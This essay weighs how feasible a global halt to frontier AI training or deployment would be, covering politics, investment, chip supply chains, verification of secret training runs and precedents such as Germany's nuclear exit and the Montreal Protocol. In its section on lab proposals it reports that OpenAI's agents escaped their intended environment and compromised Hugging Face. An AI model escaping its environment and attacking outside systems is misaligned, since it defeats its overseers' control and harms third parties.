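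Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. If so, a federal AI law in 2027 would partly be a by-product of anger about prices and corruption. People worried about AI would have been lucky, in Barry's sense, that their concerns coincided with more powerful ones.

Public opinion has changed where companies may build data centres and has probably helped to bring about some disclosure rules, but nobody has shown that it has changed how much AI the country uses. Analysts still expect robust AI investment in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). The premise about responsiveness is therefore weaker than it looks, at least for the outcomes that a halt would affect.

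### How much more effort a halt would take

A halt would hurt far larger interests than a disclosure rule does. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The first four plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, about 80% more than in 2025.

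These figures measure what companies would lose, and so how hard they might resist, but a country that considered halting AI urgent could afford the cost. If governments took over the $3 trillion and paid it off over ten years, they would pay $300 billion a year, or roughly 1% of US output. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States was spending more than a third of its output on the war. Shareholders would also want compensation for lost profits, and the industry includes more than these five companies, but even several times this amount would be affordable.

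Workers' share of income is sometimes taken as a sign of how much leverage they have left. The International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The figure leaves out the self-employed, which is probably one reason it is lower than the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite for labour's share.

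A fall in labor's share of national income is poor evidence that AI weakens workers, though it is consistent with that idea. Many things affect the share, and it doesn't measure how much stops when people stop working, which determines a strike's power. Dockworkers, for example, earn a tiny part of national income but can close a country's ports.

The premise about effort clearly holds for a return to the deployment level of 2023, which would require millions of firms to change how they work, but it holds less clearly for a freeze on data-centre construction. If Goldman Sachs is right, an election in which AI was at most one issue among several could delay nearly half of the planned American expansion. A national freeze would be a larger step in the same direction.

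### Whether competition exceeds the available effort

People who think efforts to halt AI must fall short usually cite competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing belief among developers that AI may soon have to slow down but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, every participant would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, yet each does better by racing whatever the others do. Campaigners for a pause accept the same reasoning about countries. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* says not to expect any single country to implement a pause, because that country would bear the economic and geopolitical harm while everyone shared the benefit.

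Competition is part of the drift for a laboratory or country acting alone, because it can't control its rivals. But an agreement that includes all the rivals can change the competition between them. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on whether the necessary parties could ever agree and keep each other to the agreement.

The US and Chinese governments currently show little sign of wanting to halt AI. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the same event, Trump backed more data centres (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*). He discussed AI with President Xi in Shenzhen in November and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails. In its account of the talks,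 China said AI should always remain under human control. Both positions are compatible with building stronger models as fast as possible.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed that month, would not have stopped AI from advancing even if everyone had signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and even those that did promised little. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to shared alerts about serious incidents, but to no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

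All this is evidence about what governments want now. A country that declines to sign a mild declaration may still be able to sign a strict treaty.

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and one of the people best placed to judge, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first reason bears on whether a halt is feasible, and it applies to a halt by democracies but not by authoritarian states. The other two are reasons not to want a halt. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic would lose most of its business in a lasting halt, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

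### The case that people could stop frontier training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, makes the most detailed case that a halt is reachable. It divides AI progress into better chips, larger training runs and better algorithms, and looks for a way to stop each.

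Chips are the easiest part of AI development to control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Each machine weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to build a rival supply chain. Governments could therefore restrict chip production by regulating a few factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists options that include inspecting chip plants, limiting what they make, and verifiably shutting them down.

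Large training runs are also hard to hide. As of August 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips, which use as much electricity as a small city. The buildings and their power lines show up in satellite images. A government might put the chips inside a mountain and run them on diesel, but Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that 10,000 chips would need about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need 20 tankers.

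This protection weakens with time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, then what took 100,000 chips in August 2025 will take 10,000 by about the autumn of 2027. A secret project could supply those with one tanker a day. A model stronger than today's best would need more chips and so stay detectable for longer, but the number it needs would also fall each year.

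Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to restrict research as well. They estimate that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, fewer than Scher and colleagues estimate, and expect most of them to obey a law against publishing or experimenting. They also warn that restricting research will become much harder once AI systems can do it. That warning has since become more pressing. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

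*Can a technology really be stopped?* describes a ban on stronger AI that could leave existing products alone. People could keep using ChatGPT, which "wouldn't change quite so often". This makes a halt to training politically easier, since few people would lose anything they already have, but it also means the argument doesn't show that deployment could be halted.

Supporters of a halt often cite technologies that people have renounced. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) lists human cloning, changes to the human germ line, eugenics and advanced biological weapons. These examples show that restraint is possible, but none had a large industry behind it when the bans came. Biological weapons are a mixed precedent at best, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then ran a huge secret programme for almost two decades. Scher (2025) draws on arms control in *What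 Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* and acknowledges that a halt to AI would also be hard to verify, partly because harmless and dangerous work can look alike.

### Proposals from politicians and laboratories

Some people in government and industry now support halting AI training. Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill with Casar would also direct the United States to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide, as his office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

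The votes needed to pass a ban give a rough idea of how far off it is. By Hashim's count the morning after the midterms, Democrats could have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. A bill needs 60 votes to get through a Senate filibuster, so they would need four Republicans. If the president vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of each house, or 11 senators and 29 representatives beyond their own. They would need still more votes from outside the party because not every Democrat would support a ban. A two-thirds majority is a long way off in this Congress, but Americans elect the whole House every two years and a president every four.

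More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signatories want the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. The letter states that the world lacks those means today. The signatories, who know the industry, thus think a controlled slowdown isn't possible yet but could become so.

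Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a slowdown in September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its development because its agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

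Amodei's November plan has five elements: risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, the limit on self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. He suggests that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next. A legislature that accepted the plan would create most of what it needs to enforce a halt, even if it didn't intend to. Inspectors who can confirm that a laboratory has waited 90 days can also confirm that it has waited two years, but the length of the wait changes how much a laboratory or country stands to gain by cheating.

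It isn't clear that anyone will build this machinery. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. Companies also risk little by asking for a joint slowdown, since they can continue until everyone else agrees.

### Objections from politics and economics

Critics in online discussions of these plans reply that a halt is untenable even if inspections are practical. Some argue that the profit and military motives are too strong. A few officials could have stopped the Manhattan Project, but many companies and governments now have reasons to continue developing AI. On this view, public disapproval won't stop politicians, because they see AI as the only healthy part of a weak economy and as their best chance of keeping up with China.

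Campaigners answer that they hope disapproval will work indirectly, with an alarmed public giving politicians permission to act on fears that many politicians already have. They expect a narrow gap between a public too indifferent to demand anything and one so worried that it considers scrapping advanced AI chips moderate. Such a shift would resemble the sudden revolts that Kuran studied. It could happen, but it is unclear whether the jump in effort would be large enough to change policy in Beijing as well as Washington.

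Another critic compares dangerous AI to going to work on Monday morning. Most people dislike it and could in theory all stay at home, but the structure of society makes them go anyway. The comparison also supports the view that AI could be halted, because many countries abolished Saturday working through unions, employers and law, although no employee could have done so alone.

The economic objection is stronger. Some plans would dismantle much of the supply chain for advanced chips, and critics fear that this would leave society unable to make further technological progress. If they are right, a society could reach a halt only by passing through an outcome that most people would refuse, and the narrower kind of capture basin that Kittel and colleagues use would exclude that society. The objection applies fully to a return to the deployment level of 2023, but it is weaker against plans that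 keep existing chips in monitored data centres and let factories continue to make chips for phones.

### Three large reversals

Governments have rolled back established technologies before. The best-known case involving AI was small and brief, and the two larger cases involved electricity and industrial chemicals.

| Reversal | Who had to act | Time from decision to target | What people used instead |
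| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy suspends ChatGPT, 2023 | One regulator and one company | About a day | Other tools, or ChatGPT through a disguised connection |
| Germany closes its nuclear plants, 2011–2023 | One government and four power companies | 12 years | Coal, imports and renewables |
| The Montreal Protocol ends most use of CFCs, 1987–2010 | Eventually every country | 9 years in rich countries, 23 in poorer ones | New chemicals, often from the same producers |

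Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, and use of tools to get around blocks rose.

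*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, used a larger sample and found a more mixed effect. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that investors reacted to the ban, with shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology returning about 9% less than shares in less exposed firms.

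Italy's ban on ChatGPT shows that a government can make a company withdraw an AI product almost at once. The ban is weak evidence about withdrawing AI from an economy that depends on it, because ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. People could also evade the ban by using a server abroad, which would not be possible under a worldwide halt. Output might therefore have recovered more slowly if the ban had covered every country and every similar tool.

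In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). So the American government can already stop people from using particular frontier models, but in both cases customers could use other models in the meantime.

Germany's nuclear exit is a better example of a deep reversal. Its 17 reactors supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010, and that autumn the government extended their lives by 12 years on average, despite widespread opposition. An observer at the time would probably have judged the government unresponsive to the public. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government closed eight reactors within months and set a 2022 deadline for closing the rest. The last ones closed three and a half months late.

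*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) found that the lost electricity was replaced mainly by coal and imports in the early years. It estimated the cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The government also agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

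A worldwide AI halt would differ from Germany's nuclear phase-out in two ways. AI models, unlike reactors, can be copied over the internet. Germany also reached its goal even though China has started up dozens of reactors since 2011, but a country that wanted to end frontier training worldwide would fail if another country continued.

The Montreal Protocol did achieve worldwide change in the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols and which destroy the ozone layer. The 1987 treaty required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Once substitutes proved workable, governments agreed to end nearly all use there by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to pay for the change. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined.

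Atmospheric measurements exposed cheating by showing that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising again after 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced a large part of the rise to two Chinese provinces, and emissions then fell.

The Montreal Protocol's methods could also be used for AI. A coalition could supply chips or access to existing models only to countries that joined. But CFC producers could sell the replacements, and the choice of refrigerant gave no country a military advantage. An AI laboratory has no substitute to sell for stronger AI, unless its customers are content with the models they have. Cheating would also leave less evidence, because better algorithms can stay on one computer, while CFCs released anywhere eventually reach a measuring station.

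### Untried, failed and impossible

Most kinds of halt to AI have never been attempted, though people often say that attempts to stop it have failed. No government has ordered all frontier training within its borders to stop, and no group of governments has tried to cap total AI use. Towns have banned data centres, but those bans are too recent to have measurable effects.

Persuasion has failed to halt AI. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading laboratories carried on. PauseAI complains that international summits on AI safety haven't produced meaningful regulation. California's attempt to pass a stricter law in 2024 also failed, because the governor vetoed it. These failures show that halting AI would take more effort than people have applied, but they don't show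 the most that people could apply.

Some outcomes can be shown to be unreachable. Developers have published the complete parameters of many models, and people around the world have saved copies. No authority could find and delete them all, so a world in which nobody has a capable AI model is out of reach for the foreseeable future. But none of the three halts requires such a world. People could keep copies of old models even if no company trained a stronger one, or if total use fell to its 2023 level.

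### Verdicts on the three halts

A single holdout matters more when the target is halting the frontier than when it is halting deployment. Deployment is the total of AI use everywhere, so if countries with 90% of that use stop expanding it, most of the growth stops. But the frontier is set by the strongest model anywhere. If countries with 90% of the world's computing power stop training stronger models, a laboratory elsewhere can still advance the frontier, though later and more slowly.

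The table gives judgements about worldwide targets. They assume that the actor named wants the halt and is prepared to pay heavily for it.

| Worldwide target | One laboratory | The United States alone | The United States, China and the chip-making countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stronger frontier models are trained | Unreachable | Reachable only until developers elsewhere catch up | Probably reachable within three years, but hard to maintain for decades |
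| AI deployment stops growing | Unreachable | Unreachable | Possibly reachable within ten years |
| Deployment returns to its 2023 level | Unreachable | Unreachable | Probably unreachable within five years, undecided over twenty |

A halt to training is the most feasible kind of halt because training depends on a few chip factories, large data centers and scarce skills. Once the United States and China had both decided to act, they might need three years to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, though that figure is a guess. They could probably do it faster in an emergency. The United States could stop its own companies from training within months if Congress and the president agreed, and its allies' control over chip-making equipment could delay training elsewhere. But it couldn't stop frontier AI from advancing indefinitely without China's cooperation.

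A halt would be much harder to maintain than to start. Better algorithms would let smaller projects catch up, and any of the governments might withdraw after an election or a war scare. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a monitoring regime can't last forever and that people would eventually need another way out. Maintaining the halt for five or ten years looks possible, and that would be enough if people used the time to make stronger AI safe.

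Stopping the growth of deployment would require action against many more people. The United States could freeze data centre construction within a year or two, and voters have already shown some support for this. AI use could still grow after a construction freeze, so a halt would also require limits on how much computing existing centres could devote to AI. A worldwide freeze would have to cover countries that have hardly begun to use AI and would see little reason to stop at a low level. They might accept if richer countries gave them more time and money, as happened with CFCs, so a worldwide freeze would more plausibly take ten years than three.

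One determined country could probably return its AI deployment to the 2023 level within about a decade, much as Germany gave up nuclear power, if it accepted the cost and some evasion. Five years looks too short for the whole world to do the same, because firms would have to rehire or retrain people for work that AI now does, and any country that delayed would gain an advantage over the rest. Twenty years would give people time to relearn the skills they had lost, but the policy would have to stay in place through five American presidential elections and at least one change of leadership in China.
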